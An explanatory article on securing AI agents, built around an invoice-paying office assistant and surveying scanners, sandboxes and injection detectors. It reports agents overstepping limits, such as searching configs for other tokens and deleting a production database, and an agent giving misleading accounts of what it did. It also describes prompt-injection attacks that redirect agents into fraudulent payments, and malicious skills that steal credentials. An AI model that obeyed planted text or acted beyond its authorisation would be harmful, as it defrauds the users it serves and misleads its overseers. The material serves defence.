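# What a Security Layer for AI Agents Needs to Do

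## What does a security layer for AI agents protect?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. It can send emails, edit files or move money itself, using the permissions of the person or company it works for, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. A security layer is software around the agent that tries to prevent harmful actions, detect those that happen anyway and repair the damage. It has to deal with both attackers and the agent's own mistakes.

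A security layer protects whatever the agent can reach, including the user's money, mail and documents, the passwords and access tokens stored on the same machine, and other people's work on shared systems. It also protects the agent's own settings and memory, because changes to them carry over into later tasks.

### One request, from message to payment

Suppose a small company has an AI office assistant that reads the accounts mailbox, edits files on the shared drive and pays invoices through the bank. On Friday, the bookkeeper tells it to pay the supplier invoices that came in that week and update the ledger.

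The model inside the assistant only takes in text and produces text. The harness does everything else. It is the program that keeps the model's context, routes its tool calls and returns their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant can run on the same one. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the bookkeeper's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function with particular arguments. Here the first call would be a mailbox search. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Further calls open each invoice, look up the supplier, submit a payment and write a line in the ledger. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the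 bookkeeper instead of another call.

The prompt grows with every step. Unless the harness shortens the conversation to save space, a sentence from an email that the assistant opened at step two is still in the prompt at step nine, when the model composes the payment. The loop also has a feature that helps the defender: the model never touches the bank directly. Its payment request passes through the harness as a function name and a set of arguments, which other software can read before any money moves. (A call that starts a script is harder to judge, because one line of text can set off a great many operations.)

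Writers disagree on what "harness" covers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* applies the word to the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, such as a rule that it must never submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. The broader definition is more useful for security because the model may not follow a confirmation rule that exists only in the prompt, whereas a rule enforced in the harness's code stops any unconfirmed call.

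Few companies write all of their agent's tools. They install extensions, and the three common kinds differ in what they are and where they run:

- A **skill** is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. The office assistant might have one for matching invoices to purchase orders. In its threat model of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the Cloud Security Alliance rates code injection through skills as critical, because a skill's code runs with the agent's permissions. Attackers do publish malicious skills.
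- An **MCP server** is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. The assistant's link to the bank could be one. The protocol's specification tells developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution and to distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. It also concedes that the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself.
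- A **plugin** is code loaded into the harness, where it runs with the harness's privileges. A malicious plugin could therefore read or alter the assistant's traffic, including the calls that a security check is supposed to see.

Protection for one tool may not cover others. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex (an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach) applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to provide their own guardrails.

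### Prompt injection and the limits of permission checks

Suppose one of the Friday emails contains a line, invisible to a human reader, saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the assistant to update the account number before paying. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a very similar case from the email-security company Barracuda. Hidden text in an invoice email told an AI summariser to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. An employee still had to wire the money in that case, but an assistant that pays invoices itself could send it without an employee's involvement. Attackers have begun to target agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content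 Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

The weakness comes from how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is command and which is data, so the database never treats the form's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text so far, including both the bookkeeper's request and the supplier's email. Developers can lower the odds of a successful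 attack by labelling the email as data or training the model to give instructions priority over it, but the model may still follow instructions in the email.

For this reason, David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI holds a similar view, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish (2026) agrees in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. The British agency doesn't sell agents, so it lacks the interest that companies selling them have in lowering expectations.

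Models have become harder to fool. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early models often followed a plain command that someone had added to a Wikipedia article. Newer models resist that, and attackers have turned to messages that resemble the social engineering used on people. Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025, and it worked in half of the test runs with one particular user request. OpenAI adds that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually don't catch these attacks.

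Ordinary access control does not stop the fraudulent payment. When the assistant submits it, the bank's software checks that the request carries valid credentials and that the account may pay suppliers, and both checks pass. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into anything, because the agent already has the permissions the attacker wants. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to misuse its own. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and estimates the potential damage by assuming that a successful injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

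Permissions still cap the loss. If the bank limits the assistant to 2,000 euros a day, an injection cannot take more than that. David C also passes on a stricter idea from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This would work well for an assistant that only summarises mail. Applied literally to the office assistant, it would remove the payment tool whenever a supplier's invoice is in the prompt, which is when the assistant needs it.

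So the control has to be more specific than a permission. OpenAI borrows a scheme from conventional security engineering, in which an attack needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). Here, the supplier's email is the source and the payment tool is the sink. A check between the two can compare the account number with last month's, match the amount to a purchase order, and refer any mismatch to the bookkeeper. Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes. A security layer supplements the account's general permissions by judging whether a particular action is appropriate for the task.

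### Four causes of a dangerous action

A security layer has to protect against more than attackers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic approval system in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

1. **Overeagerness.** The agent has understood the goal and goes further than the user would approve. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An office assistant might split a payment in two to get under an approval limit.
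2. **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. One entry in the log comes close to this. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
3. **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects the agent to the attacker's task.
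4. **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

The four causes leave different traces. An injection involves hostile text, which a scanner might find. With an overeager agent there is no such text, the user is genuine, and the reasoning looks like competent problem-solving until one step goes beyond what the user authorised. A company that buys only an injection filter therefore has no defence against the first two causes, which are the ones Anthropic tuned its own classifier to catch, because it had real examples of them. All four causes end in an action, so a check that stops an unauthorised deletion works whatever the cause.

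In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of web vulnerabilities, published a longer and more widely cited catalogue, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, drawing on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The first entry is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker's text replaces the user's aim. Tool misuse is the use of legitimate tools for harmful ends, and identity and privilege abuse occurs when an agent acts with credentials it should never have received. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities come from poisoned extensions and other outside components, while unexpected code execution occurs when an agent writes or runs unsafe code. Memory and context poisoning plants false information that steers the agent, sometimes weeks later. Insecure inter-agent communication lets an outsider forge or alter messages between agents, and cascading failures begin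 when other agents act on one agent's error. For human-agent trust exploitation, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives an example in *Agentic Security* that would fit the bookkeeper's office. A poisoned memory entry corrupts an assistant's policy checks, the assistant reports that a supplier payment has passed them, and the finance operator approves a fraud. The tenth entry, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended purpose and act on their own.

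The numbering of the ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) does not show how often each one occurs. The list attaches a named incident to six of the risks and none to the other four, which include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications is better supported, because the project used data from thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on "excessive agency", now third on that list. The term refers to agents with more tools, permissions or freedom than their task requires.

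The rogue-agent entry also shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. Its standard example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that, according to Sotiropoulos, hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then produced misleading responses about it. Under Anthropic's scheme, the invented task looks like an honest mistake and the misleading responses look like misalignment. A security layer doesn't need to identify the cause to block the deletion. The cause matters more afterwards, when investigators need a record from outside the agent because they cannot rely on its own account.

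### The nine functions

No one control covers this range of failures. The work divides into nine functions, which see different material and act at different moments.

| Function | What it inspects | When it acts | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Extensions and incoming text | Before the agent uses them | Malicious extensions, prompt injection |
| Gating | Each tool call and its arguments | Before the call runs, at a hook (a point where the harness pauses for an outside decision) | Destructive or unauthorised actions from any cause |
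| Intent enforcement | The fit between an action and the user's task | Before the call runs | Goal hijack, overeagerness |
| Configuration monitoring | Settings, instruction files and memory, against an approved baseline | When they change, or at regular checks | Poisoned memory, disabled safeguards |
| Extension shielding | What an installed extension reads, runs and contacts | While the extension runs | Extensions that passed the scan and still do harm |
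| Anomaly detection | Sequences of actions, against a normal pattern | During a task and soon after | Misuse spread over many harmless-looking steps |
| Audit logging | Tool calls, results and approval decisions | Continuously | Incidents that nobody can reconstruct |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of known malicious extensions, addresses and techniques | As reports arrive | Attacks that have already hit someone else |
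| Automatic remediation | The state that a harmful action left behind | After detection | Harm that got past the other functions |

In the invoice case, a scan might find the hidden line in the email. If it does not, an intent check can still detect that the bookkeeper asked for payments, not a change of bank details, and the gate can hold the tool call until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier. Remediation helps little here, because the company may never get the money back once the transfer has gone through. By contrast, if the shared drive keeps old versions of the ledger, software can fix a wrong line by restoring the last good version in seconds. How much a company should spend on prevention for a tool therefore depends on how far it can undo the tool's effects.

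### Why most alarms can be false

Several of the nine functions are detectors, which sort events into harmful and harmless and sometimes misclassify both kinds. Recall is the share of harmful events that a detector catches, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Vendors often quote these rates, but they mean little without the base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful.

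If 10 of 100,000 tool calls are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless calls. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and recall stays the same, there are only about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms (47%) are real.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

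*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harmful cases are rare, an alarm is as likely to be real as false when the false-positive rate *f* is about equal to *rb*, the recall times the base rate. The false-positive rate therefore has to be roughly as small as the base rate, and better recall hardly helps. If 10 in 100,000 cases were harmful, a detector that caught all 10 but had a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,010 alarms.

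Published figures show how demanding that is. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its approval classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the imaginary 100,000 calls, a detector with a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate would raise about 8 real alarms and 400 false ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be real.

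False alarms are more tolerable when they go to the agent than when they go to a person. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to one retry. The same 400 alarms would wear a person out. Users of the company's coding agent already accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic warns that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

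Google encountered the base-rate problem when it searched for prompt injections in an archive of the public web, which has two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. A plain search for typical phrases mostly found harmless material, much of it research papers, teaching posts and security articles about prompt injection. The team then used pattern matching to find candidates, a language model to judge the intent of the suspicious text, and human reviewers to check what remained. Each stage raises the base rate for the next, so costly but accurate checks usually belong at the end. The team found few malicious examples, and they were mostly crude, although their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A web archive is also a poor guide to the base rate in any one company's mailbox, which a single determined fraudster can change quickly.

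False alarms also add up within a task, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. If errors are independent, a task of 100 harmless calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm at a false-positive rate of 1%, a 33% chance at 0.4% and a 1% chance at 0.01%. At the 1% rate, if the Friday invoice run took 100 calls, the bookkeeper would be interrupted needlessly in most weeks.

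## How are skills, tools and incoming text scanned?

A scan inspects an extension or a piece of incoming text before the agent uses it. A marketplace can take several minutes to scan a new skill, because it examines each version once and many people may then install it. A web page or an email reaches the agent during a task, while someone waits for the result, so that scan has to be quick. Skills therefore get a wider range of methods, from a fingerprint check to a full trial run in a sandbox.

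### ClawHub's checks

ClawHub is the marketplace for skills that run on the OpenClaw agent. By February 2026 analysts had found hundreds of malicious skills there, as The Hacker News reported. OpenClaw responded by checking every published skill with VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service that Google owns:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with fixed timestamps and compression, so that the same files always produce the same archive.
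2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the archive, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.
3. It looks the hash up at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has already analysed that archive, the verdict comes back at once.
4. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive. Code Insight, a reviewer that runs on Google's Gemini model, reads the skill's main instruction file, SKILL.md, and then the scripts and other files that it refers to.
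5. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is "benign". It puts a warning on a suspicious skill but leaves it available, and it blocks downloads of a malicious one.
6. Every day it scans all active skills again, in case one has turned malicious since its approval.

Code Insight summarises what a package's contents do, regardless of its claimed purpose, according to VirusTotal's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026). It had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw packages by early February. OpenClaw warned users that the new checks would still miss some threats and that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. For example, a plain-English instruction to do something harmful matches no virus signature.

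ClawHub has added several checks since then. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan were the marketplace's main screening from February to May. In June, IT Brief UK's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026) reported that ClawHub had also added SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills, and a Skill Card that tells users who published a skill, what it does and where it came from. ClawHub verifies the card instead of copying the publisher's description.

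The full method behind OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is public. In the version of 24 June 2026, it runs SkillSpector, VirusTotal and its own static scan, then passes their raw findings to a judge, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw says the judge also considers the skill's origin and moderation history before giving a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

One of OpenClaw's own examples suggests why a judge is useful. The security company Trail of Bits publishes some overtly malicious skills for testing scanners. In one of them, SkillSpector found code that loops through the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access tokens. It rated that finding "high" but scored the whole skill at 31, with medium severity and a recommendation of "caution". A marketplace that blocked only the skills SkillSpector recommends blocking would have let this one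 through. The June recipe lists no step in which an agent follows a skill's instructions under observation, so ClawHub's verdict still depends mostly on reading the skill.

### Hashes and pattern rules

A hash match is almost never a false alarm, because someone has already examined exactly these files. Checking for one takes almost no computation, and a marketplace can act on a match without human review. OpenClaw used VirusTotal's matches to ban publishers of known malware automatically. But hash matching detects only known malware, and even correcting a typo in SKILL.md changes the hash, so the edited skill no longer matches.

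Pattern rules detect features that malicious files tend to share. Rules in YARA, a common format, combine text strings, byte sequences and logical conditions. A rule might flag a script that contains both a download command and the path to a folder of stored passwords. It can catch new malicious files, but it also flags ordinary software, since installers download things and many legitimate tools read password files.

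Counting rule matches can fail to separate malicious skills from harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran public YARA rules on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The harmless skills averaged 106 matches each, and the malicious ones averaged 60. The team set the alarm at 11 matches, a threshold they had chosen using other skills. At that threshold, YARA caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones.

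Narrower rules raise fewer false alarms but miss more malicious skills. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) tested Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns, on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Semgrep's generic rules caught none of the malicious skills, while rules adapted to the format of skills caught 34% and raised no false alarms. Many such tools also look at only one line at a time. In its audit of one scanner, itself sold as a skill, ClawHub warns users that the scanner can miss patterns for this reason and that a "safe" result is no guarantee.

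### Following data through code

Suppose the office assistant's invoice-matching skill contains a script that reads the bank token on line 10, copies it into another variable on line 40 and sends that variable to an outside server on line 90. Each line looks ordinary on its own, but data-flow analysis connects them. Without running the script, it parses the code into a tree of operations, marks the token and every value computed from it as sensitive, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a network call.

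*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's Skill Scanner, an open-source tool that appears in most published comparisons, with and without its data-flow option on two public collections of harmful and harmless skills. On SkillTrustBench, the option raised recall by 2.1 percentage points, from 79.1% to 81.2%, but raised the false-positive rate by 6.6 points, from 30.5% to 37.1%. On MalSkillBench, it raised recall by 7.1 points, from 44.7% to 51.8%, and the false-positive rate by 5.1 points, from 13.1% to 18.2%.

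Data-flow analysis raises false alarms because some skills have to send credentials to do their job. A skill that connects to an accounting service, for example, has to read its token and send it to that service, which is the flow the analysis looks for. The code shows where the token goes but not whether the skill's purpose requires it. The analysis also misses leaks when the instructions are in English. If SKILL.md tells the agent to email the ledger to some address, the agent sends it and the script contains no flow to find. Truong-Le and colleagues cite a study of skills that leak passwords and tokens, in which 76.3% of cases required reading the description and the program together.

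### Language models as reviewers

A language model can do that joint reading and notice that a unit converter has no reason to open a password file, while a configuration manager does. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that works in two stages. Ordinary software first indexes the package and searches it for suspicious code, such as commands that download a program and run it at once. These matches serve only as leads. A language model then explores the files, decodes anything obscured, compares what the skill does with what it claims to do, and rates it normal, suspicious or malicious. The "suspicious" rating is needed because the same code can be careless in one skill and hostile in another, and the files may not reveal which.

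The reviewer is a language model reading untrusted text, so a skill could contain instructions meant for it. Tencent's scanner limits the damage by allowing the model only a few tools, restricting it to the skill's own folder and never running the skill.

MCP servers need a similar review, because the agent's model treats tool descriptions as trusted context, and a malicious description can steer the model. The Tencent framework audits a server either by reading its source code or by testing the running server from outside. Both methods use criteria written in plain language, because a fixed pattern cannot express a mismatch between a tool's description and its behavior.

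Adding a language model to a scanner usually raises recall greatly, but its effect on false alarms varies. Li and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner, with its language-model option on, caught 97.0% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench and flagged 53.7% of the harmless ones. Lan and Xiao tested a language-model scanner for OpenClaw skills that caught 98% of harmful skills but flagged 90% of harmless ones. The same scanner was more accurate overall without the model. When Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with a small model, Qwen3 8B, it had lower recall and more false alarms than without the model, but the two settings also used different rules for raising an alarm.

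The choice of model matters even when the instructions stay the same. SkillTrustBench, which Tencent's lab built with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, contains 5,520 cases selected from 62,652 marketplace skills. Its leaderboard compares results from the lab's own scanner with nine models. Recall ranges only from 94.9% to 99.7%, but the false-positive rate ranges from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is also the judge in ClawHub's June recipe, where it has a different prompt and more evidence.

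These results warrant caution because the test appears to have been small and the lab built both the test and the scanner. The published rates are consistent with a test on 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills, about a tenth of the collection. At that size, the best false-positive rate would come from 2 false alarms and the worst from 31. Li and colleagues tested four language-model scanners from outside the lab on SkillTrustBench and found false-positive rates between 43% and 54%.

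### Why one scanner can score 6.5% or 91%

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged public collections into a set of 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious. On a random fifth of the set, Cisco's scanner caught 6.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the good ones. Truong-Le and colleagues tested the same product and found that it caught 91% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 55% of good ones.

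| Tester | Scanner and setting | Skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, high or critical finding | Random test part, SKILL.md only | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, high or critical finding | Three separate collections, SKILL.md only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify, medium finding or worse | Full set, SKILL.md only | 56.6% | 45.1% |
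| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector without a language model, block verdict | Full set, SKILL.md only | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, any alert | 140 skills | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with Qwen3 8B, own verdict | 140 skills | 85% | 67% |
| Li and colleagues | Cisco, default | SkillTrustBench | 79.1% | 30.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Cisco, default | MalSkillBench | 44.7% | 13.1% |
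| Li and colleagues | Cisco with a language model | SkillTrustBench | 97.0% | 53.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Cisco with a language model | MalSkillBench | 96.2% | 38.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tencent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | SkillTrustBench | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tencent, GPT-5.5 | SkillTrustBench | 99.0% | 18.7% |

The decision rule explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted a skill as flagged only if the scanner reported a finding of high or critical severity, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert of any kind. In the set of 140, the median harmless skill and the median malicious skill each drew one alert, so a threshold of one alert was certain to flag at least half of each group. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that counted findings of medium severity. On the full set, this raised recall from 6.4% to 12.7%, still far below 91%, and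 raised the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 2.5%.

The two teams also gave the scanner different input. Wang and colleagues gave each scanner only the SKILL.md file, to compare the scanners with classifiers that read nothing else. Much of Cisco's scanner examines code, but it received no scripts. The teams also ran different versions of the product, and Wang and colleagues used an older copy of one component than their version calls for.

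Results also depend on which skills are scanned. With the same default settings, Li and colleagues measured a recall of 79.1% on SkillTrustBench, 44.7% on MalSkillBench and 2.5% on HarmfulSkillBench. But the missing scripts and the strict rule are likelier causes of Wang and colleagues' low figure than the data, which probably cannot explain it. About four fifths of their malicious files come from SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench, where Li and colleagues got much higher recall. Nearly three quarters of their harmless files come from SkillTrustBench, where Li and colleagues saw a false-positive rate of 30.5%.

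Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on word frequencies. The best one caught 96% of malicious skills both on a random test split and on three collections it had not seen in training, but the share of harmless skills it flagged rose from 9.4% on the random split to 62.4% on the new collections. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in particular collections and treated an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice. The labels aren't perfectly reliable either, and the team excluded 34 skills that were labeled malicious in one collection and harmless in another.

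A company choosing a scanner can learn more from running it on the harmless skills its staff already use than from a vendor's accuracy figure. The test should use complete packages and the alarm setting the company intends to keep. Most marketplaces have a far smaller share of malicious skills than these test sets. If 1 upload in 100 were malicious, the setting that catches 91% of malicious skills and flags 55% of harmless ones would produce about 60 false alarms for each real one.

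### Running the skill in a sandbox

All these methods rely on a skill's files. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu et al., 2026) found that disguised malicious skills evaded most static scanners. A disguised skill must still read the password or delete the folder to do harm, so a tester can install it in a sandbox, have an agent use it and watch what happens.

Truong-Le and colleagues measured the value of this evidence by giving the same reviewing system different material about the same 140 skills. With only the skill's contents, the system caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When the team added a record of a sandbox run of up to five minutes, it caught 63 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones. When they also added the findings of static rules, it caught 68, again with 5 false alarms. With static findings but no sandbox record, the system became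 too conservative about flagging skills and caught only 28.

**SkillDetonate**, a tool by Ji and colleagues, watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Code has to make these requests to have an effect, however it is written.

SkillDetonate adds markers because a system call alone does not show whether a file's contents are leaving the machine. If the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a stored key, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the real contents. If the marker turns up in something the agent writes, that text must have come from the file. For scripts that compress or encrypt data, the tool tracks files and processes instead of text. Once a process has read marked data, the tool also marks every file that process writes. If the skill writes new instructions while it runs,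 the sandbox passes them to the agent so the test covers them too.

Two fixed policies determine the verdict from these observations. The first forbids sending marked data to any network address outside an approved list. The second forbids the skill from writing outside approved folders and from installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of 450 malicious test skills, which included disguised copies. It also flagged 3 of 150 harmless ones (2%), but those were only 50 skills in three versions each. Adding a third type of disguise lowered the average detection rate to 94.8%. On 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces, the rate averaged 87.3% across the original and disguised versions. The team had excluded another 81 because it could not reproduce their effects in a single Linux sandbox.

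The markers mainly reduce false alarms. When the team switched them off, recall barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16% because any harmless skill that touched a sensitive file or the network looked like it was stealing data. Most misses among real skills occurred when the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. Other missed skills needed a server or an account that the sandbox did not have.

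**SkillSentry.** An agent may open files, run commands and delete things with no skill installed, so a harmful effect in a sandbox does not prove that the skill caused it. SkillSentry, by Li and colleagues, therefore runs controlled experiments. It works out from the skill's description what the skill needs to do, searches the package for behaviour that might go further, and designs a test for each suspicion. It runs each test four times from matching starting states, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one that contains a decoy, such as a fake password file. It counts an effect against the skill only if the effect was completed, does not appear in the matching run without the skill, and falls outside the skill's advertised purpose.

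One skill in SkillTrustBench was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model to read the whole package, accepted that description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task with and without the skill, giving no confirmation. The files disappeared only when the skill was enabled.

SkillSentry's recall was 96.1% on SkillTrustBench and 94.7% on MalSkillBench, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 2.3%. In four tests on disguised skills, its recall ranged from 76% to 100%, and its false-positive rate reached 18% in one of them. SkillSentry shares two authors with the Tencent report that introduced SkillTrustBench, so its result on that benchmark is not fully independent.

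The team also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the comparison run, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10%. When the system ran skills without first reading their code to find suspicious behavior to test for, recall fell to 8% on one collection and 4% on the other. An agent using a skill for an everyday task seldom meets the condition that triggers the harmful part. The percentages suggest samples of about 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills per collection, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but such a large drop in recall is hard to attribute to chance.

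Lan and Xiao's **Runtime Skill Audit** likewise reads the skill first to decide what to test. It lists the tools and data that the skill could affect, writes a plausible user request for each risk, and prepares the files, memory and fake passwords the request needs. If the skill needs a service that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, a stand-in records what the skill tries to do with it. If a run fails before it reaches the part under test, a language model repairs the set-up and tries again.

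A language model then judges the record of the run. Unlike SkillSentry, the system counts a skill as malicious even if the agent refused to carry out the harmful step, as long as the record reveals it. In one test, a skill for tidying reports contained a script that would have sent the agent's login file to an outside server. The agent noticed and declined to run the script, but the skill still failed the audit. This rule addresses the most common cause of misses in SkillDetonate, but it makes the verdict depend more on how the model interprets the evidence.

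Runtime Skill Audit was tested on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. It caught 88% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4 (8%) of the harmless ones. With so few harmless skills tested, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

| System | Skills tested | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 600 test skills, with disguised copies | 96.7% | 2.0% |
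| SkillDetonate | 622 real malicious skills and disguised copies | 87.3% | Not applicable |
| SkillSentry | SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 100 skills | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 140 skills | 85.0% | 8.3% |

Nobody has run all four systems on the same skills, so the table cannot be used to rank them. It does suggest that sandbox testing can combine high recall with few false alarms, which few of the static scanners did.

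SkillSentry and SkillDetonate need more time and computing than Cisco's default scanner. On a sample of 200 skills, Cisco's scanner took 3.7 seconds per skill and made no calls to a language model. SkillSentry took 119 seconds and used about 188,000 input tokens per skill, and SkillDetonate took 153 seconds. A marketplace can reasonably run these slower scanners once per version, particularly if it runs quicker checks first.

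Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a first filter of this kind. The filter's setting matters a great deal, because a malicious skill that it clears never reaches the sandbox. Cisco's scanner would send 55% of harmless skills to the sandbox and miss 9% of malicious ones under the any-alert rule that Truong-Le and colleagues used. It would miss more than 93% of malicious skills with the rule and input that Wang and colleagues used. A first filter should therefore lean towards false alarms, which the sandbox can correct.

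A sandbox run that raises no alarm is weaker evidence of safety than an alarm is of harm, because the trigger for harmful behaviour may never have occurred or the skill may behave differently when it detects a test. SkillSentry reports "unresolved" when it could not exercise the behaviour it suspected. A marketplace that treated this result as a pass would be accepting a skill whose suspected behaviour was never tested.

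### Scanning text while the agent works

Every tool result passes through the harness before it reaches the model, so the harness can scan it for prompt injection first. This includes text that no marketplace reviews, such as the supplier's email that the office assistant opens.

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a detector that the company calls a prompt-injection probe scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before they enter the model's context. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe still lets the content through but adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the model should keep to what the user asked for.

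If the probe wrongly flags a genuine invoice and warns the model, the assistant can still read the amount and pay it, whereas a filter that removed the invoice would stop the job. But a warning also leaves hostile text in the prompt, and the model may follow it anyway. Anthropic relies on a separate classifier to check the resulting action. The error rates it published for auto mode are for that classifier, not the probe.

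*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard 2, a small model that classifies text as an attack or not. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to redirect agents during everyday tasks. PromptGuard 2 cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks that the agent completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Adding a larger model that checked whether the agent's reasoning still served the user's goal cut attack success to 1.75%, but task completion fell to 42.7%, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

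Detectors can raise far more false alarms on harmless text that resembles an attack. *PIGuard* (2025), by Li, Liu and colleagues, introduced a test of 339 harmless texts containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". The accuracy of existing detectors fell to around 60%, not far above guessing. An assistant that reads security newsletters or IT support tickets would often encounter such text.

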